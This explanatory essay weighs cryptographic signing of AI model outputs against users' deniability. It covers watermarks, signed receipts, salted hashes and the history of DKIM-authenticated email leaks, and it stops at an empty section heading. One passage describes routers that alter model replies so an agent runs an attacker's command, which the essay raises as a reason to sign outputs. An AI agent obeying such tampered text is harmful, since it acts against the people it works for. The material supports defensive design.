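# Should AI model outputs be cryptographically signed, and at what cost to deniability

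## Signatures, watermarks and deniability explained

A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a message with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Software publishers and mail servers routinely sign what they send. Companies that run AI models could sign the text their models write, so that a stranger holding a passage could confirm where it came from. People disagree about whether they should, because the signatures would also authenticate stolen text. This has already happened with email, where signatures that mail servers added to stop spam later let outsiders confirm that leaked messages were genuine.

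Without signatures, the usual evidence that a chatbot wrote something is a screenshot, which can't prove it. A 2023 post by the Harvard Library Innovation Lab demonstrates this with its own forgeries. It opens with a screenshot of ChatGPT explaining why signed information about origin matters. A second screenshot shows the same question with the answer "I don't know ... It doesn't, maybe?", which the author had typed into the web page using an ordinary browser. The edit is not visible in the screenshot. Three years later, the blogger meawoppl called screenshots "useless" as evidence. The logs that customers keep of their own requests are little better, since outsiders can't verify them. As of March 2026, no major AI company signed its models' text.

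Suppose a user has spent a year asking a chatbot about a medical diagnosis and a quarrel with an employer. A thief copies the chats from the user's laptop and offers them to a reporter. Some of the text is damaging, and the reporter wants to know whether the user typed those questions and whether the chatbot gave those answers. The user may say the thief made it all up. How much the reporter can verify without anyone's help depends on what the provider, the company that runs the model and returns its outputs, attached to each exchange when it took place.

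### Hashes, keys and two kinds of check

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show where a text came from. Its use here is that a provider can sign the short hash instead of the long text.

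To sign messages, the provider generates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It then combines the secret key with the message's hash to produce a signature. Checking takes the public key, the hash and the signature, and returns yes or no. The public key can check signatures but can't make them. So the reporter, who has never dealt with the provider, can check the signature on a stolen chat and be as sure of the result as the provider would be. An editor or a court can then repeat the check without trusting the reporter.

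A message authentication code uses one secret key instead of two. The sender computes a check value from the key and the message, and the receiver, who holds the same key, computes it again and compares. Anyone who can check a code can therefore also make one. If the user and the provider share a key, and a message arrives with a valid code, the user can conclude that the provider wrote it, because only the two of them hold the key and the user did not write it. The reporter cannot conclude this, even if the thief hands over the key along with the chats, because anyone with the key, including the thief, could have produced a valid code. *KeyForge* (2019), a paper on email signatures, explains that OTR, a protocol for encrypted chat, relies on message authentication codes so that either party can repudiate a transcript.

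A provider can also sign its models' output and be the only one to check the signatures. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that Anthropic and Google already do this with the blocks of reasoning their models produce. The signatures let the provider detect tampering when a customer's software sends the blocks back, but the reporter cannot use them to verify a text.

Verification can also be left to a trusted third party. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the fact that the scores a model assigns to possible next words always fall on a high-dimensional ellipse particular to that model. Anyone who knows the ellipse can easily test whether a set of scores lies on it, but working out the ellipse from the model's outputs is hard. The paper therefore treats the ellipse as the secret key of a message authentication code. It describes a hypothetical law requiring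 providers to share their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful output and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could present convincing evidence of who was right. The court would have to trust the third party, because anyone able to run the check could also forge the signature. The method also needs the scores, which a chat copied from a laptop normally doesn't include.

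### Four ways of tying a text to a model

**A signed record** is the strictest method. In meawoppl's proposal, the provider would send a small signed block of data with every response, containing the model's name, the time, a request number, the token counts (a token is a word or a piece of one), and separate hashes of the input and output. Because the block contains hashes instead of the text, the user can publish it without revealing the conversation, although someone could confirm a correct guess at a short input by hashing it. To check a stolen chat, a reporter hashes the question and the answer, compares the results with the hashes in the record, and verifies the signature with the provider's public key.

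A match would show that the holder of the provider's key vouched for exactly this question and this answer at this time. It would not prove that the named model produced the answer, since a provider could sign a false statement. It would not name the user either, because the proposed record has no field for one; the link to a person would come from the laptop where the thief found the file or from the provider's account data. But the record does cover what the user wrote, which is often the damaging part of the conversation. The proof is also easy to lose, because pasting the answer into an email leaves the record behind, and any change to the text, even cutting it down to an honest excerpt, breaks the match.

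**Signed file metadata** does a similar job for files. The main standard is Content Credentials, which the industry coalition C2PA maintains. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the software that creates a file gathers statements about its origin, wraps them into a claim, signs the claim and binds everything into a unit called a manifest. A sample result for an image in OpenAI's *Content provenance* documentation lists the issuer, the model and the time of generation to the second. Anyone can run such a check on OpenAI's public verification page, which accepts images, audio files and PDFs, or with Anthropic's free checker for files that carry its credentials.

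Screenshots, resizing and format changes can all destroy metadata, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges, so the company's tool draws no conclusion from a file without a mark. Plain text also has no obvious place for metadata, which the Harvard post named in 2023 as the first and probably main hurdle. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard addresses this by encoding the manifest as invisible characters inside the text. These persist through copying and pasting, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. In January 2026 the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that assigns a code to every character, published a document objecting that the scheme uses valid characters in a way Unicode's rules do not allow. Software that strips out unusual characters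 would also remove the manifest.

**A text watermark** lies in the choice of words, so nothing has to be attached to the text. When several words would work equally well, a secret key influences which one the model picks, and someone with the key can later test whether a passage fits the pattern. The European Union has made watermarking common. Its AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, and the code of practice for this duty calls for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. Anthropic is applying watermarks worldwide, while OpenAI applies them by default only for users in the EU.

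A watermark check gives a probability, and it establishes less than a signature does. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a detected mark shows that its model Claude was probably involved at some point, but that the test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The mark contains nothing about the user or the chat. It attaches only to words the model chose, so the user's questions carry no mark.

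Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that in OpenAI's tests, a detector set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages caught about 80% of 200-token watermarked passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where there is less choice of wording. Copying the text doesn't affect detection, but rewording it does. On 400-token texts, swapping 10% of the words for synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and swapping 25% cut it to 17%, according to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes the technology as early, with significant limitations.

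OpenAI limits access to its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, the media and fact-checkers among those eligible for Anthropic's private preview, so the reporter might well get access. A positive result would still prove little, because the thief could have had the same model write the fake chats that morning.

**A lookup in the provider's logs** does not alter the text. The provider keeps a copy or hash of what its models wrote and checks passages against its records on request. The answer's reliability depends on how long the provider keeps its logs and whether it chooses to reply truthfully, or at all. Logging is an optional extra under the EU code. It suits text better than images or sound, the law firm PLMJ notes, but it does not meet the Act's requirements alone.

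The Harvard post suggested a public version, a "hashes common" to which providers would send the hash and creation date of everything they generated. Anyone could then look up a text. An exact hash fails after the smallest edit, so according to the post, the scheme would be limited by how well approximate matching works. For the user in the example, such a database would be close to a signature, because the reporter could hash a stolen answer, find it listed with a date, and conclude that it was real.

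| Method | Who can check | What a successful check shows | After copying | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Anyone who has the record, the exact text and the public key | The provider vouched for this exact input and output at this time | Works only if the record travels with the text | Any change breaks the match |
| Signed file metadata | Anyone with a checking tool | A named issuer signed a statement about the file's origin | Survives in an intact copy of the file; screenshots and conversions can remove it | Unrecorded changes break the match |
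| Text watermark | The key holder and those it admits | The model was probably involved | Survives | Fades as the wording changes |
| Lookup in logs | The provider, or anyone if it publishes hashes | The provider has a record of a matching text | Survives | Exact matching fails; approximate matching may still work |

### What deniability means

Cryptographers pair deniability with unforgeability, and *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) defines the two together. Unforgeability means that the receiver can be confident the message came from its apparent sender. Deniability means that the receiver cannot later prove this to anyone else, so a leaked message carries no proof of origin that would convince an outsider. The two are compatible because they concern different audiences. A message authentication code on a shared key provides both, while a digital signature provides only unforgeability,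 because the evidence that convinces the receiver would also convince anyone else.

Deniability here means only that the file itself cannot establish whether the chats are genuine. It does not keep them secret, since the thief and the reporter can read every line with or without a signature. It does not make the user anonymous either, since the chats may mention the user's name, doctor and employer. A user who disowns genuine chats is still lying, and the reporter may find that out by calling the employer or noticing details that only the user could have known. A provider that keeps logs could also confirm the chats, voluntarily or under a court order.

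A user keeps full deniability when a chat exists only as a screenshot or plain copied text. A watermark makes the chatbot's answers harder to deny but doesn't affect the user's questions. A signed record of each exchange removes deniability for both, for as long as people trust the key. But a lack of signatures can hurt an honest user, because if the thief invented the chats, nobody can check the user's denial, just as nobody could check a dishonest user's.

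Some people think providers should sign every output, and others think they should create no lasting proof. A third group would mark only that AI was involved, and a fourth would offer proof that expires or convinces only chosen people. These groups disagree about who should be able to prove what a model wrote, to whom and for how long, and about whether forged chats do more harm than stolen chats that can be proved genuine.

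## The case for signing every output

Advocates of signing every output point to disputes that nobody can currently settle. For example, a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot invented, and the lawyer and the provider then disagree about what the chatbot wrote. Each can produce a screenshot or a log, but neither has to believe the other's. Flores (2026) writes in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* that in such disputes "the account that prevails is the account of whoever controlled the pipeline." The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet.

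*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), another such draft, explains that with a signed record, the provider could not deny having given a particular output for a particular input, and the customer could not claim to have asked something else. This matters most when a model gives harmful medical or legal advice. A signed record could also help a provider that a customer falsely accuses. If the provider signs every output, it can ask the accuser to produce the record and treat a missing one as a reason for doubt. It couldn't do that if it signed only some outputs. The accuser may have lost the record, though, because copying the text doesn't copy it.

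In 2023, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab proposed a download button that would give the user a signed copy of a chatbot's answer, along with context about the exchange. The signed data could include the prompt, whether a safeguard had replaced the model's first response, whether the chatbot had used outside tools, and whether the exchange was part of a longer conversation. These details matter because a user can get a chatbot to write almost anything by first asking it to play a part.

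Signatures would also help researchers, who often use models through an API. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues that found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, in use across 187 papers. Their performance differed from that of the official models by up to 47%, and about 46% of the endpoints tested failed a check on which model was answering. A researcher who published signed records alongside a paper could show that the answers came from the official provider, though other researchers still couldn't be sure of getting the same answers.

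The fourth use is trust between software agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as running commands or making purchases. Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that forwards requests to several providers. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (ICML 2026) points out that a router can see prompts and credentials and can rewrite a model's answer before passing it on. An agent that obeys the altered answer may run an attacker's command. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply so that customers' software can detect such changes. Tretyakov (2026), in *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents*, proposes a gatekeeper that verifies the signature on any incoming text before the agent's model reads it.

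An agent needs the proof for only a few seconds. Flores and Sharif both recommend that software reject a reply whose signature is more than 300 seconds old on arrival. A court or a scientific journal may need the proof years later. So the threat from routers is a good reason to sign outputs, but the case for making the signatures last rests mainly on disputes and research.

### How the March 2026 scheme works

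The March 2026 blog proposal calls a signed output "a receipt" and uses only existing web technology. For each exchange, the provider fills in six fields.

| Field | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | claude-opus-4 | Names the model that the provider vouches for |
| Input hash | SHA-256 of the input | Ties the record to one question |
| Output hash | SHA-256 of the output | Ties the record to one answer |
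| Timestamp | 22 March 2026, 14:30:00 UTC | Gives the time of the exchange |
| Request ID | req_abc123 | Identifies the exchange |
| Token counts | 1,500 in, 3,200 out | Give the length of the question and the answer |

The provider signs these fields with the model's secret key and sends the fields, the signature and a set of certificates along with the answer. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The provider uses its root key to sign an intermediate certificate for the year, and uses the intermediate key to sign one certificate per model. Browsers check websites in much the same way, working upwards from the site's certificate to a root certificate they already trust.

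The provider also publishes each model's public key in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, which can hold short text entries as well as addresses. The key for claude-opus-4 would sit under a subdomain of anthropic.com, where only someone who controls that domain can place it. When the provider replaces a key, the old one stays available at an address that includes the key's date, so people can still check old signatures.

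Someone who receives a signed record makes three checks:

1. The certificates lead up to the provider's root certificate.
2. The name on the model's certificate matches the DNS entry.
3. The signature is valid for the six fields.

If the person also has the question and the answer, they can compare the hashes. Standard software libraries already do this, and nobody needs the provider's permission to run the checks.

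The blogger estimates that adding signatures would take a provider an afternoon. The later drafts describe several complications. One is that chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the provider can't sign the complete answer before the user sees any of it. Flores therefore uses two signatures. The first arrives before any text and covers everything except the text, so the user's software can reject the wrong provider before showing a word. The second arrives at the end and covers the text. Guan hashes each piece of the answer together with the result for the pieces before it. The final value then depends on the content, order and number of the pieces, so the customer's software can tell if one is missing.

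A dishonest router could also delete the signature when it changes the text, so the customer would see an ordinary unsigned reply. Flores proposes that the provider publicly announce that it signs everything, so that software treats a missing signature as a failure. This only works if the announcement is true, which is a technical argument for signing every output instead of a selection. Flores also has the customer's software send a fresh random number with each request, which the provider copies into the signed data. Without this, a router could answer a new question with an old, correctly signed reply.

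It is also not obvious what counts as the "input". Chatbot providers add hidden instructions, and other software between the user and the model often adds instructions or retrieved documents, so the text the provider hashes may be longer than what the user typed. A user who has only their question couldn't reproduce the hash unless the provider hashed that question separately. Flores treats a mismatch as something to report to the user, not as a reason to reject the reply.

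Sharif's scheme also tries to establish which model answered. Each signature includes a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and refers to signed statements about how the provider trained and deployed the model. But these are mostly the provider's own statements. En Nakhai (2026), in the third draft of *The Crovia Seal*, calls a signed record "a receipt, not a verdict". Flores concedes that a provider can validly sign the wrong model's name, but points out that the deceived customer then holds lasting evidence of a false claim.

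These drafts come from individuals and small companies, and none is an IETF standard. Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, and the versions by Sharif and En Nakhai expired in October and November 2026. Many people are working on similar ideas. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) cites several other drafts on signed records for software agents, and *A SCITT Profile for EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Receipts* (Dawkins, 2026) proposes signed receipts for the EU's transparency rules.

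### Guessing what a hash hides

The blogger describes hashing as "Privacy by default, transparency by choice". This is right for long texts but not for short ones, because of the guessing problem mentioned in the previous section.

Suppose a record leaks that contains a hash of a user's question but not the text, and an attacker suspects that the user asked whether an employer can fire someone with a certain illness. The attacker combines 10,000 diagnoses, 100 ways of wording the question, and 1,000 variations in spelling, capitals and punctuation to get a billion candidate questions. A single modern graphics card can compute more than a billion hashes a second, so it can test them all in under a second. If the user's exact question is on the list, the attacker finds it and can be practically certain of the match.

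The answer may be even easier to guess. If the user asked for a yes or a no, the attacker needs only a handful of attempts, such as "Yes", "Yes." and "No". The OpenWallet Foundation, which develops open-source software for digital credentials, gives a similar example of a hidden age between 18 and 100, which takes at most 83 guesses. The attacker can also reuse one list of hashed common questions against every record that any user leaks, and a billion of these hashes take up about 32 gigabytes.

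Guessing quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer. Adding one word that the attacker can't predict, from a vocabulary of 10,000, lengthens the search from one second to nearly three hours. Two such words lengthen it to about three years, and three to more than 30,000 years. The attack therefore works against users who type a stock question, but not against those who describe their symptoms over several paragraphs. Chueayen accordingly tells anyone using the draft *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (2026) to treat the hash of a request as potentially personal data.

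The standard remedy is a salt, a random value that the provider adds to the text before hashing it. The provider signs the hash and gives the salt only to the user. An attacker then has to guess both the text and the salt. A 128-bit random salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so trying them all for a single guess at the text would take around 10^22 years at a billion a second. To prove what the model wrote, the user gives someone the text and the salt, and that person hashes them together and compares the result with the signed hash.

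The IETF standard *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, already uses salted hashes to let people reveal some parts of a signed document, such as an address, and withhold others, such as a birthdate. It requires a different salt for each part. A provider could likewise salt the question and the answer separately, so that the user could prove the answer is genuine without revealing the question. Salting each paragraph separately would also let users prove that an excerpt is genuine, which the March scheme doesn't allow.

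A salt prevents guessing only if the attacker doesn't have it and it goes into the hash. Sharif and En Nakhai both put a random number in the signed record, but it sits next to the hashes instead of inside them, so it doesn't help. Guan encourages but doesn't require customers to mix a random value into the hash of the question. The provider sends that value back with its reply, so it hides the question only from people who haven't seen the reply. Guan has no equivalent for the answer. Flores signs the text of a streamed answer directly instead of a hash, but this doesn't hide a short answer either, because an attacker can test "Yes" and "No" against the signature to see which one matches.

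Chueayen suggests that the issuer instead hash the request with a secret key. Outsiders then can't test guesses, but they can't check a genuine request either, so this gives up the public verification that signatures are supposed to provide.

Salting protects the record when it is shared without the conversation, but it does little for the user in the previous section whose laptop a thief stole. The user has to keep the salts to prove anything, so the thief would probably take them with the chats, and the user could not credibly deny the conversation. Fett and colleagues warn that signing personal data makes a leak worse, because outsiders can easily verify that the data is genuine. They advise people to encrypt such data in storage and delete it once it expires.

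The fields that the provider leaves readable also give things away:

- **The timestamp** shows to the second when someone used the model, and an employer could compare it with its own network logs.
- **The request ID** means nothing to a stranger, but anyone who obtains the provider's logs, by theft or court order, could use it to find the account.
- **The token counts** help an attacker discard wrong guesses, and a large input suggests that the user pasted in a document.
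- **The model name** can be revealing if the service has a narrow purpose. Fett and colleagues make the same point about credentials from a cancer research institute, which suggest that the holder is a patient.

En Nakhai's format reveals more than the March scheme. It gives the exact length of the input and output in bytes. "Yes" is three bytes and "No" is two, so a stranger can often tell the answer from its length without hashing anything, and a salt wouldn't prevent this. The format also numbers each issuer's records consecutively, so anyone with two records can work out how many outputs the issuer signed in between.

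Providers could fix much of this by leaving out the lengths and giving only the date. Fett and colleagues suggest rounding times this way when someone receives several copies of a credential and doesn't want others to link them. However, the signature would then be weaker evidence in disputes that depend on the hour, such as whether a warning from the model came before or after an accident.

### Who already signs

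Sharif wrote at the end of March 2026 that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data. On 7 August, Flores wrote that providers' responses still carried no verifiable statement of what produced them. This is consistent with the practice of the large providers, which sign some files and reasoning blocks but by then had not offered the public a way to verify ordinary text. A provider may have launched one in the four months since.

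Some smaller services do sign their outputs. EigenAI, a model service from EigenLabs, signs every API response, according to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*. The signature covers a network identifier, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined in that order without separators. It doesn't cover the time, so the signature alone doesn't show when the exchange took place. Because nothing separates the prompt from the output, someone could also move the first words of the output to the end of the prompt, and the signature would still be valid.

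Phala runs its service in secure hardware, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer and produces signed evidence of what code is running. Phala's receipts contain hashes of the exact request and response. They come from a gateway, a program that passes requests to the model, and a receipt by itself is only the gateway's record of the exchange. To learn more about the server behind the gateway, a customer has to retrieve and check separate evidence, and the amount available varies by model provider.

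A provider's signature doesn't prove that a particular model wrote an output. Secure hardware provides stronger evidence, but still not proof. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft format for receipts from such hardware, lists what remains unproven. The hardware typically produces its evidence when the program starts, not for each answer. The format covers the main processor but not the graphics chips that run most large models. Hashes of a request and a response show which texts the program signed, but they don't prove that the model produced the response from the request.

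Developers can also add signatures themselves. *llm_sign*, an open-source package, signs and checks replies with the certificate a provider's website already has, an approach similar to the March proposal. According to its documentation, not every provider signs replies, and the package has an option to accept replies from those that don't.

### Why the large providers don't

The blogger thinks money is the obstacle to signing every output. A customer who pays three cents for a contract analysis can copy the text today but can't prove that a leading model wrote it. If the analysis were signed, a hundred people could trust its origin and rely on it after one payment. The blogger also imagines signed answers as a kind of currency, which people could give to other services as proof that a model had already done the work. The provider would earn nothing from this reuse, so the blogger expects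 providers to compromise and limit resale by signing only some outputs or using signatures that expire. The blogger thinks a provider will permanently sign every output only if it values public trust more than the sales it would lose.

There are reasons to doubt that the risk of resale keeps providers from signing text. If someone reads a signed three-cent analysis instead of buying their own, the provider loses only three cents, and most people want answers to their own questions, which someone else's signed answer doesn't provide. Signing could also increase sales. The blogger suggests that software teams might refuse new code without a signed review from a particular model, and that insurers might accept signed risk analyses, both of which would require someone to pay for a call. OpenAI already signs the images its models make and lets anyone verify them, even though a signed image is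 as easy to pass on as a signed text. The blogger cites no provider that has given resale as its reason.

Liability seems at least as likely a reason that providers don't sign outputs. A signature gives every customer evidence that the provider can't dispute, including customers to whom a model gave dangerous advice. It would also commit the provider to a statement about which model answered. Flores asks providers to use a separate name for each fixed set of weights, so a provider that quietly switched customers to a cheaper version would have to disclose the change or sign a false statement. Courts can already order providers to hand over their logs, so signatures would matter less in a lawsuit than to a journalist or a customer without a lawyer, who can't demand the logs. This explanation is also an inference, and it fits the facts no better than a simpler one, that few customers have asked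 for signatures and the work takes longer than an afternoon.

Protecting users' privacy is a reason not to sign that doesn't depend on providers' own interests. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab supported signing, but warned that the signed details could "reveal too much about what users submitted". Adding salts and rounding the times would help if only the signed records leaked, but not if the conversations leaked with them.

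## The case against lasting proof, drawn from signed email

Email is the only kind of private writing that companies already sign in bulk. In February 2016, 87.6% of the non-spam messages that Gmail received had valid signatures, according to a Google figure quoted on rya.nc, the blog of someone who runs their own mail server. The case against permanently signing chatbot conversations rests largely on what happened when signed email leaked.

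### How DKIM works

Early email protocols took the sender's name on trust, so a spammer could pose as a bank or a friend. DKIM, which dates from 2007, gives the receiving server something to check. The process has three steps:

1. The company that runs a domain, such as gmail.com, generates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key on its mail servers and publishes the public key in DNS under a label called a selector.
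2. When a user sends a message, the server hashes the body and signs the hash together with details such as the sender, recipient, date and subject. It adds the signature and the selector to the message's headers, lines of technical data that mail programs normally hide.
3. The receiving server reads the selector, fetches the public key from DNS and checks the signature. Its spam filter can then take the result into account.

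A valid signature means that the message came from a server with the domain's key and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. It doesn't show who wrote the message. Under the standard, Kucherawy's *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (2011), the domain claims only "some responsibility" for it.

Most mail arrives within minutes, so the receiving server rarely needs the signature for more than a few hours. The standard does allow for systems that check the signature only when the recipient opens the message. But in two years of logs from rya.nc, a small domain that replaces its key every day, almost nobody had looked up a key after the day it was in use. This is only one domain, but it suggests that the checks happen on delivery.

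The signature stays in the stored message, and the calculation that verifies it still works ten years later. A sender can write an expiry date into a signature, but anyone checking it can ignore the date. The mail provider Fastmail set a message's signature to expire after one day, but diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, still verified a two-week-old Fastmail message by running the checking software with a false clock.

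### Weak keys, strong keys and old keys

In DKIM's early years, many signatures were too weak to prove much. In 2012 the mathematician Zachary Harris received an email from a Google recruiter and noticed that Google had signed it with a key of only 512 bits. He said he could break such a key in about 72 hours with $75 of rented computing (The Register, 2012). Harris thought the weak key might be a test for applicants, so he forged a message from one of Google's founders to the other, promoting his own website. A security notice by Orlando (2012) listed Google, Microsoft and Yahoo as affected.

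Google then moved to stronger keys, as iTnews reported in *Google hardens DKIM after founders served spoofed Gmail*. This stopped the forgeries but also made the signatures hold up for years. In a January 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News, under a comment by jgrahamc, the cryptographer Matthew Green recalls an unofficial view that short keys preserved deniability, since a signature that anyone could soon forge wouldn't prove anything for long. Green, a co-author of *KeyForge*, doesn't think short keys were the right way to preserve deniability.

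Gmail labels its keys with dates, so it is easy to estimate how long each one lasted. The key labelled 13 January 2012 signed mail until October 2016, nearly five years, which Green calls "malpractice". The next key, labelled 25 October 2016, was still in use in August 2020, when it signed Specter's *DKIM key rotation best practice* (2020), an email to an IETF mailing list. Later keys are labelled January 2021 and June 2023.

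Google stopped publishing the 2012 key in DNS after replacing it, but by then server logs and web archives held copies. Some people now collect old keys deliberately. ZK Email's October 2024 post *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a search of a million domains that cost $360 in computing. The archive's website, Proof of Email's *DKIM Archive*, has listed 1,189,696 keys from 408,372 domains.

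ZK Email can also recover a lost public key from old mail. DKIM mostly uses RSA signatures, in which the main part of the public key is a very large number, *n*. If *m* is the number that the server signs (derived from the message's hash) and *s* is the signature, then *s*^*e* − *m* is a multiple of *n*, where *e* is a known number, usually 65,537. Two messages signed with the same key give two multiples of *n*, and their greatest common divisor is *n*, sometimes multiplied by a small factor that is easy to remove. ZK Email recovered many old Gmail keys this way.

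Someone using this method has to start from mail they have reason to trust, because a forger could sign two fakes with their own key and the calculation would return that key. But deleting a public key from DNS doesn't stop people from checking mail signed with the matching private key. ZK Email wants to offer the archive to journalists and reports that lawyers have already asked for old keys.

### Leaked mail that reporters checked

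In 2016 WikiLeaks released emails stolen from the Google account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Readers had little reason to trust the source. WikiLeaks put the result of the DKIM check on each message's page and explained to journalists what it meant. *KeyForge* reports that WikiLeaks also used DKIM to authenticate mail stolen from the Democratic National Committee.

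In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica checked emails that Marc Kasowitz, one of President Trump's lawyers, had sent to a critic. The emails weren't stolen, because the recipient had passed them on. Green counts this as a use of DKIM, but ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains that Kasowitz's law firm didn't sign its mail. Google added the signature when the message reached the recipient's Gmail account, using ARC, a related standard that lets servers sign mail they receive or pass on. So a message may not remain deniable even if the sender's server doesn't sign it.

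In 2018 the Associated Press verified leaked emails that linked a Russian lawyer to Donald Trump Jr., and it has released its own checking tool.

In October 2020 the New York Post published a PDF of an email that it said came from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, whose father was then running for president. The sender appeared to be Vadym Pozharskyi of the Ukrainian energy company Burisma. The same day, the security researcher Robert Graham pointed out in Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate leaked emails* (2020) that Pozharskyi had used Gmail, so the original must have a signature, and that anyone able to export an email as a PDF could also save the raw message.

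A journalist later sent Graham the raw file of one 2015 email. Google no longer published the key, but Graham found it on the web; Briggs (2020) reproduces his suggestion that people search for it. Graham set up his own DNS server to supply the old key, and the signature was valid. According to Graham's *hunter-dkim*, a set of files that lets others repeat the test, the message came from an account that Pozharskyi was known to use and went to one that Biden was known to use, and nobody had altered the subject or the text. The signature covered the date, but a sender can write a false date, so the check could place the email only between January 2012 and October 2016, when Google was using that key.

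Graham had many doubts about where the message came from, but for this one message they no longer mattered. He could not say what the email meant. He also couldn't vouch for the rest of the laptop's mail, because some domains had never signed their messages and others had signed with keys that nobody could find any more.

Reporters still use these checks. Bloomberg News (2025) vetted thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, by combining cryptographic checks with other technical data and outside sources. Four independent experts reviewed its methods, and it "strongly authenticated a portion" of the messages. Signatures validated roughly 45% of the emails from 2013 to 2022. Roush (2025) notes in *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* that many older messages had no usable signature, so the reporters also interviewed people involved.

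In another leak that year, a site that shares leaked data with journalists posted the hacked mailbox of Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, without the technical data needed for DKIM checks. Reporters used the emails anyway. As evidence that the emails are real, Reason's *Inside Jeffrey Epstein's Spy Industry Connections* (2025) cites dozens of photos, videos, voice recordings and scanned documents that had never appeared elsewhere, and details that were not public when the emails leaked. Drop Site News says it confirmed the emails as authentic.

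A whole mailbox is hard to fake because it contains thousands of details that someone can check. A single message has few such details, so signatures probably matter most for small leaks, such as the 2015 email, from sources that nobody trusts.

### Green's argument

Green made his case in November 2020 in an open request to Google on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He argues that DKIM has to protect a message only in transit, and that proof lasting for years is an accident that mail providers should correct. The providers' customers never asked for it, and DKIM's designers did not discuss whether it was a good idea. *KeyForge* reports that Jon Callas, one of the standard's original authors, has called this lasting proof an unintended design flaw.

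Green's main objection is that lasting proof makes stolen mail more useful to thieves. Without a signature, a stranger who offers stolen mail to a newspaper has to convince the editors that it is real, and a blackmailer has to persuade the victim that others will believe it. With signed mail, anyone who guesses a password also gets proof that the messages are genuine. In the Hacker News discussion, one participant describes a criminal gang that releases a company's emails after the company refuses to pay a ransom. A journalist might fear a defamation suit if the gang had invented the messages, but the signatures remove that fear.

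Green wants providers to keep signing email, but to replace their signing keys every few weeks and publish the old secret keys, so that anyone could forge an old message and an old signature would prove nothing.

This can sound like helping people to lie, but diziet answers that the doubt would be "about facts that ought to be private". Someone who sends an email normally means it for the recipient, and doesn't intend for anyone who later gets a copy to be able to verify it.

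### Objections and replies

Readers of Green's post replied that the public benefits when it can check a politician's leaked mail. One compared his argument to telling people not to use banks because banks attract robbers. Green concedes that the best-known cases have pleased many people, for partisan reasons or because the victims seemed to deserve exposure. But he says that "bad things happen to good people too," and that everyone's mail carries the same signatures.

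Lasting proof also benefits recipients, and this objection is harder to answer. One reader wanted to be able to prove that someone had sent a promise or a threat. Another commenter, who had helped design DKIM, called lasting proof "a nice unexpected perk" and thought it useful to companies investigating employees' misconduct. Green replies that people who want to authenticate their mail can use tools made for that purpose. This works for a contract, where both sides want a record, but a person sending a threat won't choose to sign it.

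Some critics doubt that the signatures have caused any thefts. One commenter said there was no evidence that DKIM had increased the theft or publication of emails. The DKIM designer asked whether the people who stole the WikiLeaks emails had even heard of it. *KeyForge* itself accepts that the Democratic National Committee leak might well have happened without DKIM, since interested parties would have found other ways to verify such valuable mail.

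Green answers that news organisations wouldn't bother with DKIM if readers judged leaks on their content alone, and that the proof has some value to a thief even when it isn't essential. The cases support the narrower point that signatures make some stolen mail easier to publish. Nobody has shown that signatures lead to more thefts, and Barak's mailbox attracted hackers and reporters without them. Green's claim about incentives is plausible but untested, particularly for blackmail, where victims seldom go public.

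Other readers worried that publishing old keys would help blackmailers. A criminal could then write an incriminating email, backdate it and add a valid signature. Victims might know that the signature proved nothing and still doubt that their employer or a jury would understand. One commenter thought it could be cheaper to pay the blackmailer than to hire technically skilled lawyers. Signatures can also expose fakes. A participant in the Hacker News discussion reports using DKIM as an expert witness in a family dispute to show that one parent had forged an email from the other.

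Another reader responded that once a key is public, only a fool would trust its signatures. But many people wouldn't check whether the key is public. The risk that they will believe forged mail is greatest just after a provider changes its policy, and should shrink as people learn that old signatures prove nothing. This risk already exists to some extent. Green suggests that attackers may have stolen old keys, which would let them forge mail that everyone else believes. Unofficial reports about a 2026 breach at the European Commission list DKIM signing keys among the stolen data, according to CSIRT-MU's *Warning*.

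### What mail providers have done since

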